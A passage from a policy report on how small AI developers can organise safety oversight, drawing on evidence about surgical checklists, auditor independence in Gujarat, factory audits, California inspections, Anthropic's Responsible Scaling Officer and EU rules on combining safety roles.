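- **Starting point:** A hospital that already makes few of the listed errors has less to gain. The Chilean researchers suggest that the checklist may reveal which institutions have not yet reached a high standard.
- **Commitment:** Hospitals that volunteer to test a checklist probably have staff who want it to work. When a whole province introduces one, some teams may tick the boxes without having the conversation.
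- **Other changes:** Many of the studies compare one period with a later one, so they also capture anything else that improved in the meantime.

The third explanation probably accounts for some of the 47%. *Surgical checklists* cites an estimate that at least half of surgical complications are avoidable. If exactly half of deaths were avoidable too, a 47% fall would mean that the 19-item checklist had prevented nearly all the avoidable deaths, which is a lot to expect.

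Surveys of checklist use have a similar weakness. *Compliance with the World Health Organization’s surgical safety checklist*, which covers 172 health facilities in Ethiopia, found that using the checklist was associated with lower mortality around the time of surgery. But well-run facilities are more likely both to use a checklist and to keep their patients alive.

Surgery is still a favourable case for checklists. The listed errors are well known and change little from year to year. The people who do the check are in the room with the patient and can correct a mistake before the operation. A caterer who fills in a temperature log at the end of the week does so too late to correct a problem when it happens.

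### Checklists and templates for AI

Much of the advice to small firms that use AI starts with paperwork. *Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (Joshi, Hassani et al., 2025), a white paper led by the Vector Institute in Toronto, recommends that small and medium-sized firms begin with basic compliance checklists, data management templates, and ethics training. Firms can add formal risk management and advanced monitoring as they use more AI. The recommendations come from a review of existing frameworks and weekly discussions with industry experts, and the paper does not report testing them.

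This order makes sense for a firm that uses AI to summarise meetings. It is riskier for a developer, which would fill in its templates before it had a formal process for finding out what its model does. The caterers' experience suggests that a firm that starts this way may come to see filling in the templates as the whole task.

In *Lightweight AI Governance (LAIG) Framework for SMEs*, Młodawski and Wolniak propose making the paperwork part of engineers' daily work by using the code repository, the shared store where programmers keep their code and a record of every change. They based the framework on the EU AI Act, two management standards and interviews with five Polish start-ups of 10 to 60 people.

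The repository also holds seven documents that follow the order of Annex IV, the part of the Act that lists what the technical documentation must contain. The process has five stages:

1. A developer fills in a short form about the system's purpose, data, users and human oversight.
2. A language model drafts the documents and inserts a marker wherever its confidence is low.
3. Someone with knowledge of the subject corrects the draft, resolves the markers and approves the text.
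4. Software turns the approved documents into an up-to-date technical file.
5. The software then checks that every requirement has an entry, or a one-sentence explanation of why it does not apply, and that no markers remain. If the check fails, it blocks the release and creates a task to fix the problem.

This design has some advantages over a folder of forms. The documents change along with the code, so they are less likely to describe an old version. Each change has a date and an author, which makes it harder to fill in a year of records just before an audit. A missing entry blocks the release, so a busy team cannot put the paperwork off until afterward.

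But the software can only check that text is present, not whether it is true or whether a hazard the company marked "not applicable" really does not apply. Młodawski and Wolniak write that blocking incomplete changes eliminates the risk of merely declaring compliance. This is too strong, and they later acknowledge that teams may treat the templates as a formality. An automatic block could even make this worse. An engineer with a release deadline has a strong reason to write whatever will pass the check, and the completed file then becomes an enabling device.

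Nobody had tested LAIG when the paper appeared in December 2025. Its example is a fictional company, FinPay, with 40 employees and a credit-scoring product. FinPay's 17-page technical file and its developers' view that the process felt natural are also fictional. Młodawski and Wolniak planned pilots in finance and health to measure the time spent, how many corrections auditors made and the quality of the results. They also consider the basic version best suited to low and moderate risks, whereas credit scoring is a high-risk use under the Act. A high-risk provider would also need stronger controls.

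A small developer could improve on LAIG by having the software check results as well as documents. For the pharmacists' model, the software could run the 500 dangerous drug pairs through each new version and block the release if the model missed more than an agreed number. An engineer can type "yes" next to "tests completed" without running any tests, but would have to tamper with the automated tests to fake their result. Teams using LAIG are already meant to set thresholds for accuracy and fairness, so this would be a small extension.

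### Which AI risks suit a checklist

No study has compared AI developers that use checklists with developers that do not, so what follows is an inference from the other fields. A checklist should work best for a risk that is known, so it can be written down in advance; stable, so it will be the same at the next release; and checkable, so a second person could confirm the answer. The table applies these criteria to the pharmacists' company.

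| Risk | Known | Stable | Checkable | Suits a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A former employee can still download the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can switch the service off at night | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a drill | Yes |
| The model gives wrong advice about a newly approved drug | Yes | No | Yes | Only if someone keeps the list of drugs up to date |
| Users get past the safeguards with new wording | Yes | No | Only for wording already tried | Partly |
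| A new base model has a dangerous ability that the old one lacked | No | No | Not until someone thinks of it | No |
| Pharmacists start to use the model for an unexpected purpose, such as dosing animals | No | No | Not until someone notices | No |

A checklist's value depends on how much of the total risk it covers. Let *c* be the share of the total risk that comes from listed hazards, and *e* the fraction of that share that the checks remove. The checklist then reduces the total risk by a fraction *ce*. But people who complete a checklist may stop looking for other hazards. If this increases the unlisted risk by a fraction *d*, the net reduction is *ce* − (1 − *c*)*d*.

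Suppose the checks remove half of the listed risk (*e* = 0.5), and neglect raises the unlisted risk by a quarter (*d* = 0.25). In a mature field where the list covers 90% of the risk, total risk falls by 42.5%. For a new kind of model where the list covers only 30%, total risk rises by 2.5%. These invented numbers illustrate how an equally careful list could help a surgical team but slightly increase risk at an AI developer.

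The unlisted risks need an open-ended search by someone who knows the model and its users. A checklist can at least ensure that this search happens. One item could require an engineer to spend a day before each release trying new ways to get harmful answers, and to write down what they tried. Another could require someone to read a random sample of real questions and note any unexpected use. METR's benchmark thresholds are similar in that a fixed check can trigger a wider investigation. These items do not guarantee a good search, but a reviewer can see from the notes whether it was serious.

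The company should add whatever the search finds to the list. If pharmacists are asking about animals, it can add tests of veterinary doses or block such questions, and check this at every later release. If the list stays the same through several versions of a model, there may have been nothing new to find, but it is more likely that nobody looked, as with the caterers who never reviewed their plans.

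## What is lost when one person holds several safety roles

A release checklist can require an engineer to search for new hazards and keep notes, but the notes are useful only if someone reads them critically. At a small developer, that reader may be the engineer who wrote them. Suppose one engineer at the six-person company that serves pharmacists trains the model, tests it, builds its filters, monitors it in use and recommends its release. This arrangement saves the company several salaries but may reduce safety in five ways.

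### Five costs of combining roles

The roles compete for the engineer's time. If the engineer divided a 40-hour week equally among all nine oversight functions, each would get about four and a half hours, with nothing left for product work. The split is unlikely to be equal, because the engineer can always postpone testing a drug pair for another week when a customer wants a new feature.

Combining roles can also create a conflict of interest, where someone gains from doing one of their jobs badly. The engineer may own shares that would rise in value if the new version won a hospital contract, and a failed test would delay the contract. Even without lying outright, the engineer could skew the results by rerunning a failed test until the model passes, or by recording a dangerous answer as "borderline".

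Self-review is a problem even when the reviewer has nothing to gain. If an engineer trains a model on the assumption that pharmacists ask only about adults, their tests will probably cover only adult doses, and the model will pass them. The engineer's honesty does not help them notice that the tests leave out children.

An engineer who holds several safety roles may also lack the expertise for some of them. A two-person team that fine-tunes a model on virology papers, for example, would need to understand machine learning, virology, computer security and the law, and is unlikely to know all four well. A programmer who reads the model's answer to a laboratory question may not recognise a dangerous improvement on the published method.

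Finally, the company depends on one person. An engineer who is on holiday or ill for 30 days a year misses about 12% of the year's 260 working days. If nobody else can interpret an alert or switch the service off, a fault that appears on one of those days can't be dealt with until the engineer returns. If the engineer resigns, the company also loses the reasons for past decisions, such as why a filter blocks a particular drug name.

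Fixing one of these problems may not fix another. Extra hours relieve the pressure on testing but don't reveal the engineer's blind spots. A deputy who can switch the service off covers the engineer's absences, and can reduce self-review by also reading the test results. An outside reviewer can better handle conflicts of interest, but won't be there at night to shut down a faulty model.

### What combined roles make easier

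Separating the roles has drawbacks too. If one person finds faults, another builds filters and a third decides on releases, each fault is handed over twice, and the tester may forget to mention a detail. If each handover takes a day, a dangerous answer found on Monday does not reach the person who can approve the repair until Wednesday, whereas an engineer who holds all three roles might repair it the same day.

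The person who trained a model also knows things about it that a newcomer would have to discover. For example, they may remember that the training data contained few examples about kidney disease, and so test the model on that topic first. An outsider who has a few weeks and doesn't know this could spend most of that time testing subjects where the model is reliable.

Combining roles can also give someone the authority to act on a problem they find. If the engineer who finds a fault on Friday also decides whether Monday's release goes ahead, they can stop it without having to persuade anyone.

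The gains from combining two roles are largest when both need the same knowledge, as testing a model and building its filters do, and much smaller when one role is to question the work done in the other.

### Why measured tasks crowd out unmeasured ones

When several tasks compete for one person's time, that person tends to neglect the ones nobody can measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in their theoretical paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991).

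In a simple version of their model, an engineer spends *t*₁ hours on new features and *t*₂ hours looking for hazards. The strain on the engineer, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on the total. The company pays a fixed wage, plus a bonus of *b*₁ for each hour's worth of features and *b*₂ for each hour's worth of hazard search. The engineer is willing to divide time between the two tasks only if

*b*₁ = *b*₂ = *C*′(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

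An extra hour on either task must earn the same reward, and that reward must just offset the extra strain. If *b*₁ is larger than *b*₂, the person earns more money for the same effort with every hour they move from hazards to features.

The company can count features, but it can't easily tell a careful search that found nothing from no search at all. It therefore can't base a bonus on searching, so *b*₂ is zero. If features earn a bonus of €10 an hour, the engineer gains €100 by skipping a ten-hour search and building features instead. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be best even when one task is easy to measure. They assumed that people do some work willingly without a bonus. Under a fixed wage, the engineer has no financial reason to shift that effort from the search to features.

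Shares, or praise from the founder or a grateful customer, can have the same effect as a cash bonus. The measured task can also be a safety task. If the company judges the engineer by the number of test questions run, the engineer may test 500 familiar drug pairs instead of spending the day on an open-ended search for new hazards.

The model also implies that tasks that are easy to measure should go in one job and the rest in another. The employer can then reward the measured work strongly without drawing effort away from the unmeasured work. A company with two engineers could pay one a bonus for building features and give the other a fixed salary to look for hazards. A company with only one engineer could drop the bonus or reserve fixed hours for looking for hazards.

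The effect is strongest when any effort a worker puts into one task comes entirely at the expense of the other. If looking for hazards also shows the engineer how to improve the features, a bonus for features will encourage some searching. The model explains why neglect is likely, but it doesn't measure how common neglect is at AI developers.

### How much a second checker adds

The harm from self-review depends on how often a second person would have caught what the first one missed. Suppose two checkers each miss a fault with probability *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one checker's misses give no information about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same faults.

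To find the probability that both miss, give each checker a variable that equals 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two variables is 1 only when both miss. Its average is the product of their separate averages, *p*², plus their covariance. Each variable has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the covariance is *r* · *p*(1 − *p*), and

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The table shows the result for 100 faults when each checker misses 20% of them.

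| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Faults that the second checker adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

The bottom row shows one person checking twice and repeating every error. In practice, someone who checks again after a night's sleep will catch some slips, such as a mistyped dose. But an engineer who didn't think of children at first is unlikely to do so the next day.

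A second checker adds little if they share the first one's assumptions. If each checker misses 20% of faults and the correlation between their misses (*r*) is 0.5, the second misses 60% of the faults that got past the first. Two engineers who learned about the model from the same documents and imagine the same users could easily miss the same faults.

A less skilled checker with different blind spots may be more useful than a skilled one with similar blind spots. If two checkers' misses are uncorrelated, the probability that both miss a fault is the product of their miss rates. If the first checker misses 20% of faults, an outsider who misses half would leave 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% undetected. A skilled colleague who also misses 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first checker's, would leave 12%. The outsider is the better choice as long as they miss fewer than 60% of faults.

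The value of *r* for small AI developers is unknown, but a company could estimate its own by planting faults. If two testers each miss 20 of 100 planted faults, including 12 that both miss, then *r* = (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of fault the company thought to plant.

Checkers with independent pay and careers can still make the same errors. For example, two outside laboratories that run the same public benchmark may miss the same dangers. Two colleagues with the same boss may have very different ideas about what could go wrong, but one who finds a fault may have a reason to keep quiet about it. A company needs to consider both problems.

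### Auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured how often auditors concealed problems when the audited firm hired and paid them. The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized industrial plants, most of them textile factories. Each plant had to send the state regulator a private auditor's yearly report on its pollution.

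The rules already limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the arrangement for two years:

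- They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

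Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old arrangement. The auditors there had reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat readings found 59% over. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. About 44% of readings were actually over it, so the auditors had concealed roughly two violations in three.

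Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few extreme readings at plants under the old arrangement, and it was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest values.

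Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. They reported compliance less often at the plants where the researchers assigned and paid them, so the change in reporting did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Only the random assignment and central payment made the auditors more independent of the plants. The higher fee, the repeat measurements and the bonus for accuracy were separate incentives. The researchers applied all of these together, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The timing suggests the bonus mattered, because the pollution levels auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend when the bonus began.

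Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe. If the plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, even with some repeat measurements.

The EU Code lets an AI developer choose and pay its own outside evaluator. The same arrangement was the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat. The Code's rules on conflicts of interest may help, but Gujarat had rules against false reports too. The experiment suggests that a regulator should also have someone repeat a sample of the evaluator's tests.

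### Private audits of factories

Having a firm pay for its own audit may do less harm when the firm has little control over the audit. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply multinational companies. One auditing firm carried out all the audits, looking for violations such as locked fire exits and underpaid wages.

Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per factory audit. They recorded 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the multinational buyer, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories do not explain these results. But they did not randomise who paid, and nobody repeated the audits to see which count was more accurate.

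The 8% difference is small compared with the results in Gujarat. One reason may be that the buyer nearly always decided who would pay, so the factory had less chance to choose a lenient auditor. Another may be that the audits differed from each other in only one part of the Gujarat package, and none included repeat measurements or a bonus for accuracy.

Each extra course in auditing skills was also associated with 0.14 more recorded violations, so about four courses were associated with the same increase as having the buyer pay. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference. For an AI developer, this suggests that an evaluator's practice in testing models may be a better guide to how well they find problems than their academic qualifications.

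Short and Toffel later reviewed many studies of private auditors. According to Harvard Business School's summary of that review, *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, auditors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the client, can sell it other services, face more competition, are paid directly by the client or have less training. A consultancy that hopes to sell a developer its safety filters would therefore be a poor choice to test whether the developer's current filters are good enough.

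### State inspections in California

Government inspectors are independent of the firms they visit and can also enforce the law. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied inspections by Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator. Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. The researchers compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms.

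Levine (2012) told a committee of the US Congress that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. Evidence suggested that the reduction in injuries lasted at least five years. If both figures are accurate, the average cost of an injury fell by about 18%, so inspections may have prevented serious injuries more effectively than minor ones. The firms had 34 employees on average, which makes the study more relevant to small developers than most research on audits.

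Although the regulator chose firms at random, the study was not a fully randomised experiment. The researchers did not have the list the regulator had drawn from, so they had to find matching firms themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor classifies the study as nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate.

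The study compared an inspection with no inspection, so it can't show whether an equally skilled inspector employed by the firm would have done as well. Levine suggests that inspections may have increased compliance because firms corrected the violations, learned from the inspector or paid more attention to safety afterwards. Only the inspector's willingness to report violations depends directly on independence.

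The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed jobs or sales, but their estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out anything from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 9%.

| Study | Independence | Other parts of the treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Random assignment and central payment | Higher fee, repeat measurements, bonus for accuracy | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance, and pollution down 0.21 standard deviations |
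| Short and colleagues | The buyer pays instead of the factory | None, but the researchers did not randomise who paid | 8% fewer recorded violations when the factory or its agent pays |
| Levine and colleagues | A state inspector with no ties to the firm | Enforcement, advice and greater attention to safety | 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs |

Together, these studies support outside checks that have consequences. They offer less support for independence alone, because only the factory audits come close to isolating its effect, and that effect was small.

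### Internal audit at AI developers

A company can also create some independence among its own staff by setting up internal audit, the last of the three lines, which reports to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that AI developers need this because outside evaluations mostly cover what a model can do. A model may pass those tests even if the company stores its weights carelessly or lets a manager override a failed safety check. The paper finds little evidence that anyone provides assurance over a whole company's controls against such failures.

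Gomez and colleagues divide the possible audits into three levels:

- **Model:** Auditors check whether the safety tests measure what they should and whether safeguards work. This needs scarce specialists, and the results go out of date quickly.
- **System:** Auditors examine the security, monitoring and incident response around the model. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this work.
- **Governance:** Auditors examine who may approve a release, who can object and whether the company follows its own rules. This is the cheapest level, and its results last longest.

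A governance audit is probably the first kind of audit a small developer could afford. For the pharmacists' company, an auditor might spend two days comparing recent releases with the approvals on file. This could show that the right person had approved a version, but not that its advice on drugs was safe, so if the company bought nothing else, it might comply only on paper.

A company can have its audits done by employees, an outside firm, or a chief auditor on staff who brings in specialists. An outside firm is more independent, but it exposes confidential information to more people. According to the paper, the mixed arrangement has advantages because the chief auditor can decide what each specialist needs to see. A company of ten people could hardly afford a full-time chief auditor, so an outside firm is the more realistic choice.

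Yearly audits can also come too late. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases at once, long after anyone could have stopped the earliest. More frequent audits would give earlier warning but take up more of the developers' time. The paper compares designs in theory and does not test whether internal audit makes an AI developer safer.

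### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Even a large developer may give one person several oversight roles. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the best-documented example, since most published frameworks do not mention a comparable executive. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives the officer duties that fall under several oversight functions. That version took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

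| Duty of the officer | Kind of oversight |
|---|---|
| Approving decisions to develop or release models | Owning the release decision |
| Judging, with the chief executive, whether a risk assessment is adequate | Challenge |
| Overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it has enough resources | Support and monitoring |
| Receiving and dealing with reports that the company has broken the policy | A channel for staff concerns |
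| Deciding how to interpret the policy | Setting the standard for all the others |

The current policy gives the officer both first-line and second-line work, so the ambiguity that Stelling and colleagues noticed in an earlier version remains. Someone who shares the final decision on a release is best regarded as one of its owners, so someone else has to provide the independent challenge.

The combination could cause trouble if an employee complained that a release had broken the policy. The officer might have approved the release, might receive the complaint, and could decide what the policy meant. The officer's other jobs can add to the conflict. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in 2024, according to AI Productivity. Under the EU Code's standard arrangement, the executive who monitors risk may not also run research.

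Anthropic has some protections against this. Staff can report a problem anonymously and can choose to send it to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets a quarterly update on reports of possible breaches, including those the company found unsubstantiated.

The board has less control over the decision itself. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer normally approve each Risk Report, the company's assessment of the dangers of its models, before sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees can appoint some of the directors. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

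Outside review is also limited. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. A full outside review of a Risk Report is required only if a model could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the published version leaves out important information. The Trust can request a review in other cases and, according to Anthropic, has had to approve the choice of reviewers since April 2026. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI considered the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

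A small developer could easily copy the route for complaints about the officer by giving staff the contact details of a board member who does not work at the company. This does not work if the founders are the only directors. Anonymity would be harder to copy in a company of six.

### When independent reviewers lack context or power

Some people who build models object that an outsider knows too little about the system to find the important faults, and that the company can ignore the outsider's findings. Both problems are real but can be reduced.

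The factory audits offer some evidence against the objection about context. A returning auditor presumably knew the factory better than a new one, yet teams with a returning auditor recorded slightly fewer violations. But factory auditors look for standard problems that a trained visitor can recognise, such as a missing fire extinguisher. The faults of a fine-tuned model depend more on its data and users, so being new is probably a bigger disadvantage for an AI evaluator.

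The outsider doesn't need to match the engineer's knowledge. With the miss rates used above, an outsider could miss up to 60% of faults and still be as useful as a skilled colleague whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the engineer's. This advantage disappears if the outsider borrows the engineer's assumptions, so a developer could ask the outsider to list hazards independently before the engineer briefs them.

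Even a good reviewer adds little if the company ignores their findings. In the example with 100 faults, a second checker whose misses are uncorrelated with the first checker's finds 16 of the 20 faults that the first missed. If the company repairs only half of those 16, 12 faults remain. The same number would remain if the second checker were a colleague whose misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the first checker's, and the company repaired every fault they found.

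Gujarat shows how an audit system can fail for this reason. Before the experiment, the regulator considered the audits too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plant owners went to court to abolish the requirement, arguing that the regulator did nothing with the reports. Yet the regulator could impose serious penalties, and in the year before the study it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants at least once. More accurate reports reduced pollution because the plants had reason to expect a penalty.

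A reviewer also needs to comment before the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it by then. Anthropic plans to work towards completing outside reviews before the board's review, but they would still come after the executives' approval. The pharmacists' company could do better by giving the reviewer the test results a week before each major release. If the chief executive wanted to go ahead despite an unresolved objection, they would have to explain why in writing and send a copy to a director outside management.

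## Rules in other fields on who may hold which safety roles

Lawmakers in other fields have already decided which safety jobs one person may hold. A joinery, a maker of medical software and an airline with one aircraft all have safety duties but too few people to give each one to someone different. Workplace safety law lets small firms combine the most roles, while the rules on personal data, medical devices and aviation each keep at least one job separate.

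### Workplace safety in the European Union

Under Article 7 of Directive 89/391, the EU's basic law on workplace safety, an employer normally chooses one or more employees to run the firm's prevention work (EUR-Lex, *Council Directive of 12 June 1989 on the introduction of measures*, 1989). If nobody in the firm is competent, the employer has to bring in an outside service. Each member state may also let competent employers do the work themselves in types of firm it defines by size and activity.

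The directive leaves the size limit and the required training to the member states, but it requires that the employees who do the work have enough time for it and that the employer not penalise them for it.

The outside service's role is to supply knowledge the employer lacks, not to check the employer. The directive allows self-review where national law permits it, so the owner of the joinery with eight workers can assess the saws, choose the guards and then judge whether the guards are good enough.

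Workers and the state provide the checks. Employers must consult workers in advance about who gets the safety job and which outside service to hire. Workers who think the precautions are inadequate can appeal to the safety authority, and their representatives can give inspectors their own account during a visit. The owner can therefore hold nearly every safety role but cannot control the employees' route for complaints. How well these checks work depends on whether staff dare to complain and how often inspectors visit, and visits have become less common.

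### Germany's trained owners

German firms must normally appoint a company doctor and a safety specialist, both of whom can come from outside the firm. In firms with more than 20 staff, they must provide a basic amount of support each year, from half an hour per employee in the least dangerous industries to two and a half hours in the most dangerous. The owner of a small firm can instead take a course and then call them in only when needed.

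VBG's *Betriebsärztinnen und Betriebsärzte sowie Fachkräfte für Arbeitssicherheit* (2024) sets out the current terms, in force since December 1, 2025. VBG is an accident insurer for about 1.8 million companies, from architects' offices to temporary-work agencies. The owner must take an active part in running the firm, which may have up to 50 staff in most industries and up to 30 in some riskier ones, including engineering and medical research. The course takes nine hours in most industries and 21 in the riskier ones, and the owner has two years to finish it. After that, the owner needs at least three hours of further training every three years.

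The owner uses the firm's risk assessment to decide when to call in a doctor or specialist. The rules require the owner to consider doing so on specified occasions, such as a new way of working, an accident investigation or a cluster of health problems. The firm must keep proof of the training, a current risk assessment and any reports from advisers for inspectors. If the owner does not meet these terms, the firm goes back to the standard arrangement.

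Under the standard arrangement, a 40-person design agency in the least dangerous group must have at least 20 hours of professional support a year. Under the owner model, the owner takes a nine-hour course and then buys as much support as the owner thinks necessary, which could be none. Owners with up to 20 staff can instead take a slightly shorter course and get help from a competence centre, but they too decide when to ask for it.

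Relying on owners to judge when they need a specialist is a weak point, because they tend to take a clean accident record as proof that they have no serious hazards. An inspector can see from the file that the owner attended the course, but would find it harder to tell whether the owner should have called a specialist.

The scheme may still be a sensible compromise. Groß writes in the accident insurers' journal that firms with up to 50 staff make up about 96% of German workplaces. Regular visits to all of them would take a lot of doctors' and specialists' time. Groß also describes talks among experts on how to give owners in the scheme more lasting support, which suggests that a single course is not enough for some owners.

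The rules require proof of attendance and paperwork, but no comparison of injuries. Simply comparing firms that use the owner model with those that don't could mislead, because owners who volunteer for a course may already care more about safety. An insurer could instead compare firms just below the 50-person limit with firms just above it. Detecting a halving of rare serious accidents takes about 45,000 worker-years per group. If every firm below the limit used the owner model, the study would need about 900 firms of 50 people on each side for one year. If only a third did, the difference between the groups would be much smaller, and the study would need roughly 10,000 firms on each side for one year, or 2,000 for five years.

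### Japan's safety and health promoters

In Japan, the Industrial Safety and Health Act requires workplaces with 50 or more workers to have a licensed health manager and an industrial physician. A workplace with 10 to 49 workers needs only a safety and health promoter or, in lower-risk work such as office work, a health promoter. People can qualify through experience or a short course, which takes about ten hours for safety and health promoters and five for health promoters. Regional centres offer free occupational health advice to workplaces with fewer than 50 workers. As in Germany, we can infer little about results from the training requirements.

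Germany and Japan make different people responsible for safety. A trained German owner can order a new extractor fan the same day, but also has to pay for it and may prefer to believe that the old one is good enough. A Japanese safety promoter is usually an employee with other work, who has less reason to play down the hazard but may have to persuade the boss to spend the money. A small AI developer faces the same choice when deciding whether to give safety work to the founder or to an engineer.

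### Data protection officers

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires some organisations to have a data protection officer. The officer advises on the law, monitors whether the organisation obeys it and deals with the regulator. Under Article 37, the officer can be an employee or an outside contractor, and a group of companies can share one. Under Article 38, the officer can do other work if it creates no conflict of interests. Organisations may not tell officers how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it, and officers report directly to top management.

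In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as a conflict of interest. An employee of a German company was data protection officer for that company, its parent and its German sister companies. He also chaired the works council, the elected body that represents staff. The companies removed him as officer at the state regulator's request, and he sued.

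The Court of Justice of the EU held that a data protection officer may not have other duties that involve deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer has to review those decisions independently. It left national courts to apply this test case by case. It also allowed countries to make officers harder to dismiss, as long as a company can still remove one who has a conflict of interest. In June 2023, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a works council chair cannot also be the data protection officer, since the council decides which staff data to request and how to use them.

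Whether a data protection officer has a conflict of interest depends on what they decide in their other roles, whatever their title. *Two hats, many clashes*, by the law firm Matheson, gives chief operating officers and chief technology officers as common examples of people with a conflict. Combining oversight jobs can also create a conflict, because the head of an oversight department decides how that department uses personal data. In 2020, Belgium's data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed the department for compliance, risk management and audit.

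The conflict rule has no exemption for small firms. Many of them need no officer, however, because the duty to appoint one depends mainly on what data an organisation processes and on what scale. Suppose the chief engineer at the pharmacists' company decides to store users' questions and train the next model on them. If the company needed an officer, the engineer could not take the post. An outside officer who worked a few hours a month for each of several companies could take it, and the company would not have to hire an employee.

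### Makers of medical devices

Article 15 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires every maker of medical devices to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. This expert has to ensure that:

- the maker has properly checked each device before release
- the technical file is up to date
- the maker watches for problems after sale
- the maker reports serious incidents

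A larger maker must employ the expert. A micro or small enterprise, with fewer than 50 staff, may use an outsider who is "permanently and continuously" available. MDCG's *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023), which representatives of the member states endorsed, explains that the expert need not be available 24 hours a day, but the contract must ensure that they can do the routine work and respond in time. The expert needs the same qualifications as at a larger company: a relevant degree and a year's experience with the regulation or quality management of devices, or four years' experience without the degree.

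The strictest separation applies to medical device makers outside the EU. They need an authorised representative inside the EU, and the maker and the representative must each have a compliance expert. The same person may not serve both, even if the maker and the representative belong to one large group. If the maker is small, the two experts also may not come from the same outside firm. The MDCG reasons that the representative is supposed to add a second level of scrutiny, which would be lost if one person did both jobs.

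The rules are looser within the maker. Neither Article 15 nor the guidance prevents the compliance expert from also designing the device. A founder with an engineering degree and the right experience could design a heart monitor and also be responsible for making sure the company checked it properly. For riskier devices, a notified body provides the independent check. This is an outside organisation that assesses the device or the maker's quality system before sale. Whether a maker needs one depends on how dangerous the device is, regardless of the company's size.

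The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would relax both parts of this arrangement. It would remove the list of qualifications, and a small maker's outside expert would still have to be available but no longer "permanently and continuously". It would also reduce the role of notified bodies for medium-risk devices. The Commission wants to cut costs in an industry where about 90% of companies are small or medium-sized. But the expert and the outside check can each make up for weaknesses in the other, and a small maker could have a less available expert and a lighter check at the same time. The proposal was still going through the legislative procedure in March 2026, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Medical devices* (2026).

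### Small airlines

Under European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rules, an airline names a manager for each of four areas: flight operations, crew training, ground operations and keeping the aircraft airworthy. One person may hold several of these posts and may also be the accountable manager, the executive who answers for the whole operation.

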